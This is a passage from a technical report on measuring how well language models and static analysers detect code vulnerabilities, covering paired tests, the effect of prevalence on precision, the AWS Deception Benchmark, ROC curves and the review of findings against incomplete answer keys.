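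The difference in length also matters for the design of the test. *TREAT* (2025) shows a model both versions of a function together and asks it to label each one. A model could then do well by guessing that the longer version is the fixed one, which it could not do if it saw one version at a time.

### Training on pairs and training with reasoning

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task, can raise F1 without teaching a model to recognize fixes. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. For the safe examples, they used either unrelated functions or the fixed versions of the vulnerable ones. Some models learned to give only a verdict, while others also learned to write out their reasoning. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are typical, and the last column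 gives Youden's J:

| Safe code in training | Reasoning | Safe code in test | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | no | unrelated | 85% | 24% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Unrelated | no | fixed versions | 97% | 94% | 72% | 0.03 |
| Unrelated | yes | fixed versions | 69% | 65% | 64% | 0.05 |
| Fixed versions | no | fixed versions | 78% | 68% | 68% | 0.10 |
| Fixed versions | yes | fixed versions | 60% | 54% | 60% | 0.06 |

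After training on unrelated safe code, the model did well on test data of the same kind but flagged 94% of the fixed functions as vulnerable. Its F1 was still 72%, which hides most of the failure. Huang and colleagues say that training with reasoning lowered the false positive rate to 65%, but recall fell by almost as much, so the model was mainly flagging less code overall. Training on the fixed versions was best at separating vulnerable functions from fixed ones on this test, but its J was still very low, at 0.10.

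Larger fixes were easier to recognize. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on pairs without reasoning, its J was about 0.08 on pairs with nearly identical code and 0.28 on the least similar group. The correlation for individual samples was weak, and they acknowledge that small changes would be harder for a human expert too.

### Retrieval and agents

*Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that try to improve detection by looking up similar code or descriptions of known flaws and adding them to the prompt. The best combination of system and open model got 22% of PrimeVul pairs right. One system running on Llama-3.1-8B had an F1 of 0.67 and a pair-correct of 0.00, which are the scores it would get by flagging everything. In a separate analysis, a detector given the relevant knowledge directly, instead of having to search for it, still scored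 only 0.51.

Fang and colleagues' *AEGIS* system retrieves code from the rest of the project. One agent marks suspicious places in a function, and another traces the variables involved through other functions and files. A third argues for and against a vulnerability from this trace, and a fourth checks the argument. The system got 122 of PrimeVul's 435 pairs right, while ReVD, a fine-tuned model in the same comparison, got 78.

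ReVD, however, has the higher net score, 68 pairs to AEGIS's 59, because AEGIS reversed 63 pairs and ReVD only 10. Fang and colleagues argue that ReVD's net score benefits from its tendency to flag code, since a model that rarely clears anything will rarely reverse a pair. But frequent flagging also leaves fewer chances to get a pair right, and the two effects cancel out if the flagging is random. The more practical difference is that ReVD caught 74% of the flaws to AEGIS's 50%, but also flagged 58% of the fixed functions to AEGIS's 37%.

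In *MetaVul*, Ceka, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and changed its harness, the instructions and code around it. An optimizing agent repeatedly rewrote the harness based on its performance on 202 pairs. The researchers then tested the resulting harnesses on 430 PrimeVul pairs not used in the optimization. Pair-correct scores rose by 5.6 to 25.8 percentage points across the four models used for optimization. A harness developed with Claude Opus 4.6 also raised the score of the newer Opus 5 by 14.7 points.

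These gains need some care, because the improved harnesses made the detectors flag less. A random detector that went from flagging 90% of functions to flagging 50% would raise its pair-correct from 0.09 to 0.25 without learning anything. The results for GPT-4o on all 435 pairs make it possible to check for this:

| Harness | Correct pairs | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Net correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
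| Original | 74 | 58% | 54% | 0.55 | 18 |
| Optimized | 103 | 43% | 33% | 0.49 | 42 |

The last column is recall minus the false positive rate, all multiplied by 435. It more than doubles, so the new harness helped the model tell the versions apart, although an evaluator who looked only at F1 would have rejected it.

### The objection that the function is not enough

Risse, Liu and Böhme object to judging functions in isolation at all. By their count, nine in ten recent papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection treat the task as labelling single functions. In popular datasets, they found that many vulnerable functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them, and that many functions labelled "safe" would be vulnerable if called differently. The libgit2 flaw described earlier is an example, since the danger comes from a caller that does not check for a NULL pointer.

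A cautious detector that sees only one function might treat all of the function's inputs as untrusted. It would rightly flag the vulnerable version, then flag the fixed version because of another input that the callers in fact check. This could explain many of the pairs in which both versions were flagged. Cichoń and Dmitruk give no human accuracy for these pairs, so it is unclear how high a detector could realistically score on them.

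One response is to give the detector the missing code, as Fang and colleagues did. Their system still failed on 72% of pairs, so lack of context is probably not the whole problem, although the system may not always have found the right code. Another response is to use only pairs that a reader can judge from the function itself, which Cichoń and Dmitruk recommend for future tests. TitanVul, a dataset that supplied most of the pairs for optimizing MetaVul, was filtered with language models to select such pairs.

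### The objection that a fix may leave other flaws

A fix usually deals with one flaw, and the function may contain others, as ZeroPath noted when it adapted the PrimeVul test for Claude Opus 4.6. A model that flags both versions may have found a flaw that the fix left in place, and the test then penalizes a correct answer. A model can also get a pair right for the wrong reasons. Errors in the original labels would also make the results less accurate.

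Asking about a specific type of flaw, as Ullah and colleagues did, removes much of the ambiguity but also makes the task easier, because the detector no longer has to work out what to look for. Evaluators can instead ask an open question and check whether the explanation matches the known flaw, but this approach has the grading problems described earlier.

Leftover flaws are also unlikely to explain results as extreme as GPT-5.2's. It flagged 84% of the fixed functions, and nearly all of the ones it flagged would need to have another real flaw. The objection does not apply when a detector clears both versions, as Qwen3-Coder did with 45% of pairs, because it then missed the known flaw, whatever else the code contained.

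### The objection that near-twins are unusual

Someone scanning a project rarely has to distinguish two almost identical functions. Most safe code looks quite different from vulnerable code, and detectors clear it more often. The Llama model that flagged 94% of fixed functions flagged only 24% of unrelated safe ones. A false positive rate measured on pairs will therefore usually be higher than the rate on ordinary code.

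Fixed code matters because it stays in the project, and a team that scans regularly will run the detector on it repeatedly. If the detector cannot recognize the fix, it will keep flagging the code, and the team cannot use it to confirm that a repair worked. The same weakness may affect code that was safe from the start because its author included the right check. An AWS test examines a related problem using safe code designed to look dangerous.

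A paired test measures one specific ability, so a detector that scores low may still be useful for finding flaws. A detector with a net score near zero could help narrow a large project down to the functions that handle risky operations. A person or another tool would then have to decide which of those functions are vulnerable.

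## Why precision and specificity come apart when vulnerable code is rare or common

Evaluators build paired tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. In most projects, only a small minority of functions are vulnerable, but in a queue of suspected flaws that another tool has already filtered, the majority may be. People who check a detector's alarms want to know what share will be real, which depends on the prevalence of vulnerable functions as well as on the detector. Some evaluators therefore argue that a precision figure is useful only if it applies to the prevalence where a team will use the detector.

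### How precision depends on prevalence

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and S the specificity. Among N samples, πN are vulnerable, and the detector flags a share R of them, which gives πRN true positives. The other (1 − π)N samples are safe, and the detector wrongly flags a share 1 − S of them. Dividing the true positives by all the alarms cancels N and gives the precision:

```
precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)(1 − S))
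```

The detector in the earlier table of four counts has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. At a prevalence of 10%, the formula gives a precision of 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, which matches the table. With the same recall and specificity, precision would be 89% if half the functions were vulnerable and 7% if one in 100 were. F1 would be 84% at a prevalence of 50%, 59% at 10% and 14% at 1%.

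Recall and specificity stay the same as the proportion of vulnerable code changes, because recall uses only the vulnerable samples and specificity only the safe ones. This assumes that each class keeps the same kind of samples. Adding safe functions that are much simpler than the original ones, for instance, would probably raise specificity.

The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

```
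real alarms / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × R / (1 − S)
```

A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate is 8 times as likely to flag a vulnerable function as a safe one. For half of its alarms to be real, this ratio of recall to false positive rate must equal the number of safe functions per vulnerable one. With 99 safe functions for every vulnerable one, a detector with 80% recall would need a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

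Prevalence also depends on what counts as a sample. If each file has 20 functions and each function independently has a 1% chance of being vulnerable, about 18% of files contain a vulnerable function. Precision measured on files is therefore weak evidence of precision on functions, even in the same project.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same argument to systems that watch computers for signs of an attack. It starts with a medical test that gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people to produce false positives. Most people guess a much higher figure because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake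 known as the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day. It suffers two attacks a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 2 records in 100,000 are evidence of an attack. A detector that flagged all of these records and only 1 in 100,000 harmless ones would have a precision of 66%. If its recall fell to 70%, its precision would fall only to 58%. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce precision to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

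Axelsson found no experiments in computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate, but cites studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. These suggest that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half of its alarms were false.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) cites Axelsson's paper as a historical example of a problem that still affects the field. *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (Biggio, 2024), a commentary on that work, adds that when malicious events are very rare, even an extremely low false positive rate is typically unacceptable.

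### The AWS Deception Benchmark

In September 2026 Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), released Deception Benchmark, a test of how often models mistake safe code for vulnerable code. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes the test's 14,822 samples, which are in 16 programming languages and cover more than 70 CWE types. The safe samples contain patterns that usually indicate a flaw, along with a protection that prevents an attack. One example is a web application that puts a visitor's input into a database query but parameterizes the query, as the fixed shop code does.

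AWS generated new samples for the benchmark, so models could not have seen them in training. It tried each sample on leading models and made it harder if they judged it correctly. It left out samples that stayed easy.

The score uses 9,695 of the samples. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 6,988 of these are code-level challenges, in which a small change separates the vulnerable version from the safe one. The other 2,707 use the same code in different surroundings. For example, a program might let an attacker make a server send requests to internal machines, but a network rule supplied with the code blocks those requests, so the detector has to take the rule into account.

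Several reviewers checked each label without seeing each other's answers or the original reasoning. When they disagreed, AWS compared the reasoning and sent unresolved cases to people. It moved samples with disputed labels to an unscored pool rather than changing the labels, and repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples. People then checked 100 random samples and found no wrong labels, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

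AWS tested 12 models with two prompts. The direct prompt asked for a verdict. The other, which AWS calls proof-of-exploit prompting, asked the model, as the name suggests, to support a verdict of "vulnerable" by showing how an attack would work. The table gives some of the results, with Youden's J calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Flaws missed | False positive rate | J |
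|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | direct | 52.2% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | direct | 53.8% | 0.2% | 95.7% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | exploit | 75.8% | 16.4% | 32.5% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | direct | 54.9% | 0.9% | 92.5% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | exploit | 58.9% | 23.1% | 58.6% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | direct | 60.2% | 1.5% | 81.0% | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | exploit | 77.7% | 33.6% | 10.1% | 0.56 |
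| Llama 3.3 70B | exploit | 72.2% | 44.2% | 10.2% | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | exploit | 75.8% | 7.0% | 42.7% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | direct | 77.3% | 5.2% | 41.5% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | exploit | 79.3% | 16.8% | 24.9% | 0.58 |

With the direct prompt, every model caught at least about 95% of the flaws but had a false positive rate of at least 41%. The accuracy and error rates imply that about 52% of the scored samples are vulnerable, so a program that flagged everything would be about 52% accurate. Opus 4.8 was only slightly more accurate than that. The exploit prompt lowered every model's false positive rate by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed between 7% and 44% of the flaws. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than GPT-5.4 with this prompt.

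AWS considers a detector ready for production only if it misses fewer than 10% of flaws and wrongly flags fewer than 10% of safe samples. No model met both limits with either prompt. Even this standard may be too low for some uses. A detector with both error rates at exactly 10% would have a precision of 90% if half the code were vulnerable, 50% if a tenth were, and 8% if one sample in 100 were.

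### Two detectors at four prevalences

The next table shows what the formula gives for GPT-5.6 Sol with the direct prompt and GPT-5.4 with the exploit prompt if their error rates stay at the levels AWS measured. The last two columns show results for a program that flags everything.

| Prevalence | GPT-5.6 Sol precision | GPT-5.6 Sol F1 | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 F1 | Flag-all precision | Flag-all F1 |
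|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 0.95 | 98% | 0.79 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 52% | 0.68 | 87% | 0.75 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.19 | 42% | 0.52 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.02 | 6% | 0.11 | 1% | 0.02 |

GPT-5.6 Sol cleared only 7.5% of the safe samples, but on a test set where 90% of the samples were vulnerable, it would have a precision of 91% and an F1 of 0.95. Its precision would be high almost entirely because most of the samples were vulnerable. Only 100 of every 1,000 samples would be safe, so flagging nearly all of them would still produce fewer than 100 false alarms.

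GPT-5.4 would have the opposite problem. Its specificity is 90%, and 87% of its alarms would be real on a balanced test set. But in a project of 10,000 functions, 100 of them vulnerable, it would find 66 of the flaws and raise about 1,000 false alarms. A reviewer would have to read 16 alarms to find each real flaw.

Prevalence can also change which detector looks better. GPT-5.6 Sol has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 when more than about 61% of samples are vulnerable, and a lower F1 when fewer are. The ranking of the same detectors could therefore differ between two papers without an error in either.

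The reliability of a "safe" verdict also depends on prevalence. Axelsson notes that when attacks are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detector. If one function in 100 were vulnerable, 99.6% of the functions GPT-5.4 cleared would be safe, compared with 99% of all functions. If 90% were vulnerable, only 23% of the functions it cleared would be safe. For a team that uses a detector to dismiss items from a list of likely flaws, the share of cleared items that are safe matters more than precision.

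### High specificity from rarely flagging anything

A detector can have high specificity simply because it rarely flags anything. In *Guessing As A Service*, Panebianco, Isgrò and colleagues (2025) tested PDBERT, a small model fine-tuned to detect vulnerabilities, on 31,326 pieces of code from Big-Vul, a widely used dataset of C and C++ functions. About 21% of the pieces were vulnerable. PDBERT had a specificity of 0.99 and a precision of 0.91, but it found only 43% of the flaws.

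The researchers then gave PDBERT 12 short samples, most of them written to contain an obvious flaw or its fix. One of the vulnerable functions copied input of any length into a 256-byte space in memory. Another passed a client's notes to C's `printf` function as formatting instructions, which can let whoever wrote the notes read or change memory. PDBERT labelled all 12 samples safe, including the six vulnerable ones, so its specificity on this small set was 100% and its recall was zero.

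Panebianco and colleagues conclude that PDBERT had probably learned the code style or other irrelevant patterns of Big-Vul. It was also trained on other code from that dataset, so its good scores there may not carry over to other projects. Twelve samples are too few to estimate its recall in general, and the researchers call for larger tests. Still, the flaws were simple enough that missing all of them is a bad sign.

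Two other models in the study show how misleading specificity and accuracy can be:

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Mistral v0.3 7B | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Mistral scores far higher than Llama on accuracy and specificity, but a program that flagged nothing would have been 79% accurate. Llama flagged most of the code and Mistral flagged very little, but they have the same J because the gap between the percentage of vulnerable code flagged and the percentage of safe code flagged was equally small for both. Mistral's few alarms were still more informative than Llama's, since 46% of the code it flagged was vulnerable, compared with 21% of the whole dataset.

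Static analysers can behave like Mistral. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, compared Bandit, a common static analyser for Python, with the language model DeepSeek-R1. Two experienced programmers labelled 100 pieces of Python code that GPT-4o had written while under a simulated attack. The published rates fit a sample of 52 vulnerable pieces and 48 safe ones, which gives these counts:

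| Detector | Flaws found | Safe code cleared | Recall | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 11 of 52 | 45 of 48 | 21.2% | 93.8% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 of 52 | 37 of 48 | 71.2% | 77.1% | 77% |

Bandit had higher specificity and marginally higher precision than DeepSeek-R1, but it missed nearly four-fifths of the flaws. Li and colleagues attribute its specificity largely to a bias towards labelling code safe. The two detectors' precision would stay close however common vulnerable code was, because each flagged vulnerable code a little over three times as often as safe code. DeepSeek-R1 found more than three times as many flaws as Bandit. It flagged 48 pieces of code in total, close to the 52 that were actually vulnerable, but only because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

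### Operating points and curves

Many detectors score each sample and flag those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. Each threshold gives a recall and a false positive rate, which together are called the detector's operating point.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical. Random flagging gives a diagonal line from the bottom left, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. A point's height above the diagonal is Youden's J. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable sample scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Neither the curve nor its area depends on prevalence.

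A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at the same thresholds as a ROC curve, but it depends on prevalence. If prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, GPT-5.4 with the exploit prompt would stay at the same point on a ROC chart, while on a precision-recall chart its precision would drop from 87% to 6% and its recall would stay at 66%. The precision-recall curve shows the workload more directly, but only if the test set has a realistic prevalence or the evaluator adjusts precision with the formula.

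A language model that answers only "vulnerable" or "safe" gives a single operating point. To draw a curve, an evaluator needs a score, such as the probability the model assigns to the word "vulnerable". Changing the prompt gives another point, but it may also change how well the model separates the two classes. AWS's results don't fully separate these effects. GPT-5.4's J was 0.18 with the direct prompt and 0.56 with the exploit prompt, but J is always small when a detector flags nearly everything. The model may have become better at recognizing safe code, or it may mostly have started flagging less code of both kinds.

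Opus 5 with the direct prompt missed fewer flaws and raised fewer false alarms than Opus 4.6 with the exploit prompt, so it is the better choice at any prevalence if the rates hold. The choice between Opus 5 with the direct prompt and GPT-5.4 with the exploit prompt depends on how harmful each kind of error is. In 10,000 functions with 100 flaws, Opus 5 would find about 28 more flaws and raise about 3,100 more false alarms, or roughly 110 extra false alarms for each extra flaw. That could be worthwhile for software that controls a medical device but not for a small internal tool. If half of the functions were vulnerable, there would be only about one extra false alarm for each extra flaw.

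### Misses at a fixed false alarm rate

A team that can check only a limited number of alarms may prefer to cap the false positive rate in advance. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* proposes the Vulnerability Detection Score (VD-S) for this purpose. VD-S is the share of flaws a detector misses when its threshold keeps the false positive rate at or below a chosen limit, so a lower score is better. The paper sets the limit at 0.5%.

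VD-S can rank detectors differently from F1. When researchers fine-tuned and tested models on Big-Vul, StarCoder2 had the highest F1, at 68%, but missed 69% of flaws when the false positive rate was limited to 0.5%. CodeGen2.5 missed fewer flaws at that limit, 62%, despite a slightly lower F1 of 67%.

The full PrimeVul test set has 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 safe ones, so the limit allows 126 false alarms. CodeBERT, another model from the study, missed 88.8% of the vulnerable functions at this limit after training on PrimeVul. It therefore found about 78, and if it also raised all 126 false alarms, its precision was about 38%. These models are old, and their scores are useful mainly as examples of the measure.

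VD-S does not depend on prevalence, so it can help explain why a model does worse on a new dataset. After training on Big-Vul, StarCoder2 scored an F1 of 68% on Big-Vul but 3% on PrimeVul, and its VD-S worsened from 69% to 97%. A lower share of vulnerable functions could have caused some of the fall in F1, but could not by itself have changed VD-S. The model must have been worse at separating vulnerable functions from safe ones on PrimeVul.

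The right limit on the false positive rate still depends on how common vulnerable code is. At a rate of 0.5%, a detector that caught every flaw would have a precision of 67% if one function in 100 were vulnerable, but only 17% if one in 1,000 were.

### How far the AWS error rates apply to ordinary code

The AWS samples are unusually hard because AWS kept the ones that fooled leading models. The selection seems to have affected the safe samples most, since models given the direct prompt still caught nearly all of the vulnerable ones. The published false positive rates are therefore probably much higher than they would be on ordinary code. Huang and colleagues' Llama model showed the same kind of gap between fixed functions and unrelated safe ones.

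The results in the worked cases would change a lot if most of a project's safe code were less deceptive than AWS's. Suppose that only 5% of it is as deceptive, and that GPT-5.4 wrongly flags 10.1% of that code, as in the test, but only 0.1% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate would be 0.6%, and its precision at a prevalence of one in 100 would be 53% rather than 6%. The 5% and 0.1% are invented, but forecasting precision for a particular project requires estimates of figures like these. The simplest way to get them is to run the detector on a random sample of the project's own code and have people check the alarms.

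The selection could also distort comparisons between models. If AWS used one of the 12 models to choose the samples, that model would have an unfair disadvantage, because the samples it judged correctly would be more likely to be changed or removed. A model released later would not have this disadvantage, which could explain part of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 with the direct prompt. The 12 models do not include GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that AWS mentions for its advanced hacking abilities.

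AWS has a commercial interest in the results, because a test on which general-purpose models do badly could help sell specialized tools. On November 30, 2026, it announced Project C2, a service that combines AI with automated reasoning, a way of checking programs by mathematical proof. KBY Technologies' *AWS Project C2 Claims 800 Bugs Found in 22 Open Source Projects* reports that access is limited. AWS has published the test samples but kept the labels private to stop developers from training models on the answers, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores.

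The main finding is still worth taking seriously, for two reasons. Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite did poorly, with a false positive rate of 89% under the direct prompt and 45% under the exploit prompt. Cichoń and Dmitruk also found high false positive rates on fixed functions from real projects.

### Single prompts, agents and proof of safety

AWS gave each model a single prompt and no tools, while many security products let an agent open files, run code and check its conclusions over several steps. AWS acknowledges that it did not measure such systems, but argues that a single prompt shows whether the model itself understands the code.

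An agent can also collect evidence that the prompt does not contain. In *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded*, Markovic (2026) reports that an agent reviewed 9,967 high-severity cloud security findings and changed the rating of 75% of them. About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from beyond the flagged resource. Although these findings were about cloud systems and the figures don't measure how often the agent was right, they suggest that a detector limited to one piece of code will often lack relevant information. Missing information cannot explain all of the errors in the AWS test, however, because AWS says that models ignored protective network rules placed next to the code.

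AWS's main reply is that no test can confirm code is safe the way a working exploit confirms it is vulnerable. An agent that claims to have found a way into a program can try it, but a failed attack does not show that the code is safe, since a different attack might work. AWS adds that extra passes mostly repeat the same judgment, so an agent is still limited by what its model understands.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it repeats the first one's mistakes. At a prevalence of 10%, GPT-5.4 with the exploit prompt would have a precision of 42%. If a team added a second check with the same error rates but independent mistakes, and kept only the alarms that passed both, precision would rise to 83% and recall would fall from 66% to 44%. If the second check made exactly the same mistakes as the first, precision would stay at 42% and recall at 66%. Real checks probably fall somewhere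 in between.

AWS's argument is weaker when an agent gets new information, such as by opening the file that calls a function or reading the server's settings, instead of asking the same question again. An agent can also reject a particular alarm without proving that the whole function is safe. If a detector reports SQL injection in the fixed shop code, the agent can run the code with the input `x' OR 'a'='a` and see that the database looks for an item with exactly that name. This is good evidence against the reported flaw, though the function could have others.

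An agent may reject a real flaw because it fails to build a working attack. The exploit prompt has a similar weakness, although AWS did not have the models run their attacks. The prompt reduced Llama 3.3 70B's false positive rate from 84% to 10% but raised the share of flaws the model missed from 1% to 44%.

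## The case for counting confirmed discoveries, and the trouble with incomplete answer keys

People who scan whole projects mostly want to know how many real flaws a detector finds and how much work it takes to confirm each one. They rarely ask for specificity, which depends on what counts as a safe item in the scan. In one test, described below, an agent raised 284 false alarms in about 7,000 files and 800,000 lines of code. If each false alarm fell in a different file, specificity would be about 96% counted by file and 99.96% counted by line, but precision was 14% in both cases.

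A confirmed flaw is useful even if the other findings are wrong, because someone can now fix it. The main drawback of wrong findings is the time people spend checking them. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes security researchers as used to losing time on possible flaws that turn out to be unexploitable. At 14% precision, a reviewer reads about seven findings for each real flaw.

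### Findings with no match in the answer key

The answer key for an open-ended scan usually lists flaws that someone has already reported. A finding that the grader doesn't match to the list isn't necessarily false. It could be a real flaw that nobody had reported, or a listed flaw that the grader failed to recognize.

*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write inputs that trigger 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in V8 and SpiderMonkey, the programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox. The work also uncovered three real flaws that were not in the answer key. One let an attacker escape V8's sandbox, and Google paid a $20,000 bounty for it. A grader that checked only for the intended flaw would have recorded a failure.

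A hypothetical example shows how an incomplete key distorts the scores. Some code has 50 flaws, and the key lists 20 of them. A detector reports 40 findings, of which 12 match the key, 10 are real but unlisted, and 18 are false.

| | Unmatched findings counted as false | All flaws known |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 12 of 40 (30%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Recall | 12 of 20 (60%) | 22 of 50 (44%) |

Measured precision is too low whenever some findings missing from the answer key are real. Measured recall can be wrong in either direction, but it will be too high if the listed flaws are easier to find than the unlisted ones. Nethermind, a company with an automated auditing tool, argues that EVMbench, a test built from audits of blockchain programs, cannot measure false positive rates because its answer key is incomplete.

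### Reviewing every finding

Evaluators can avoid relying on an answer key by having people check every finding. Semgrep, which sells a static analyser, did this in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). It ran Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini on 11 open-source Python web applications, asking about each of six types of flaw separately. Its researchers checked all 445 findings by hand and tested most of them on running software.

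| What the flaw lets an attacker do | Claude Code, real findings | Codex, real findings |
|---|---|---|
| Get around login or permission checks | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Open other users' records by changing an identifier (IDOR) | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Reach files outside the permitted folder (path traversal) | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| Alter database commands (SQL injection) | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Make the server send requests | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
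| Run scripts in a visitor's browser | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| All types | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls the 14% and 18% "true positive rates", but they are precision, not recall. Its "false positive rates" of 86% and 82% are the shares of the agents' findings that were false, not the shares of safe code that the agents flagged. Semgrep acknowledges that it could not accurately measure missed flaws in real applications.

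The two lists set some upper limits on recall. Codex found 8 path traversal flaws and Claude Code found 5. At least 8 therefore exist, and Claude Code's recall for that type was at most 5 out of 8, or 63%. Codex found none of at least 13 IDOR flaws, so its recall for that type was zero.

The researchers may have encouraged false alarms by telling the agents in the prompt that someone had reported several flaws of the type in question, whether or not the application had any. Some false alarms were still reasonable suggestions, such as parameterizing an SQL query that was already safe. Others were hard to spot, and many IDOR findings looked correct until the researchers tested them. Both models are well behind current ones.

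### Reviewing a random sample

If the list is too long to check in full, people can check a random sample and report an interval. Suppose a detector reports 400 findings, and 30 of 100 chosen at random are real. The usual approximate 95% interval for precision is:

```
precision ± 1.96 × √(precision × (1 − precision) / findings checked)
= 30% ± 9 percentage points
```

The full list would then contain between 84 and 156 real findings. Checking only 25 would double the margin to 18 points. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who start with the most convincing findings will measure a precision that applies only to those. Findings from a single project are also often related, so 100 of them provide less evidence about other projects than the formula implies.

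*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* compared 11 tools on 24 open-source projects and modules by sampling up to 300 findings per tool and project, 6,442 in total. Codex then inspected the relevant project's code and labeled each finding as real or false. People checked 621 of these labels and found 94% correct. The check included findings from every tool and project, so small groups were overrepresented. Weighting the groups by size raised the estimated accuracy to 98%.

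Codex labelled 5,896 of the findings, or 92%, as false. That total mostly reflects the tools that report the most, and individual tools varied widely:

| Detector | Real findings in C and C++ | Real findings in Java |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 20 of 22 (91%) | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 54 (26%) | 14 of 77 (18%) |
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 102 of 729 (14%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |
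| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 19 of 414 (5%) | not tested |
| IRIS, which combines GPT-5.4 with CodeQL | not tested | 57 of 268 (21%) |

Codex's 91% is based on only 22 findings, so as an estimate for similar projects it has a 95% interval of roughly 72% to 97%. Codex also graded its own findings, which could have raised its score. The human check probably covered most of them, since it sampled up to five findings labelled real and five labelled false for each tool and project. But the study reports label accuracy only for all tools combined.

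The study's other test used 265 known vulnerabilities and counted as false any finding in the vulnerable files that didn't match one of them. The researchers accept that some of these findings could be real but expect few to be, because the tools raise so many false alarms elsewhere. That reasoning is weak in Codex's case, because its precision was 46% on this test but 80% on the 24 projects, where each finding was judged on its own merits. The two tests used different code, so the incomplete answer key may explain only part of the gap.

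Precision also changes which agent looks cheaper. Claude Code cost $1.77 per finding and Codex $2.93, but each real finding cost about $8.30 with Claude Code and $3.70 with Codex. People's time probably costs more than either agent. The researchers spent over 150 hours examining 355 findings and the causes of the false alarms, or about 25 minutes per finding. At that pace, a reviewer would spend about half an hour per real flaw with Codex and two hours with Claude Code.

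In 63% of the false alarms, the detector mistook harmless code for something relevant to security. Nearly half of these came from one tool, IRIS with the older GPT-4. In another 15%, the detector did not follow the code far enough through other functions or files. Claude Code, for example, reported a memory leak in Linux because it missed that the calling function releases the memory. In a further 9%, the detector overlooked a protection or another important step, such as releasing memory.

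Many false alarms can have the same cause. CodeQL reported 6,345 possible null-pointer flaws in the multimedia project GPAC, and 4,827 of them came from one coding convention. The functions involved never return a null pointer when used as intended, so their callers do not check for one. A reviewer who notices this can dismiss those findings together, which takes much less time than checking each one.

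### Confirming findings automatically

A program can confirm some findings by running an attack and checking for its effect, such as a crash. This works better for memory errors than for missing permission checks, which do not cause crashes. If the confirmations are correct, the share of findings confirmed this way is a lower bound on precision, because a failed attack does not rule out a flaw.

Other systems filter the list with a series of automated checks. Nethermind's validation step cut 3,230 findings to 798, while recall on EVMbench fell by 7 percentage points to 67%. The step therefore removed three-quarters of the findings but only about a tenth of the listed flaws that the tool had found. Some of the other rejected findings may have been real flaws missing from the key, but recall doesn't measure how many.

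Even a crash can be misleading, because it may come from a different flaw. Lee, Liu and colleagues ran each input on the vulnerable version of the software, the version with the fix, and the latest version. They then compared three ways of grading the results with manual review, which credited the agents with 464 successes:

| Grader | Successes credited | Wrongly credited | Missed | Precision | Recall |
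|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash on the vulnerable version | 581 | 117 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Crash before the fix, clean exit after it | 289 | 29 | 204 | 90% | 56% |
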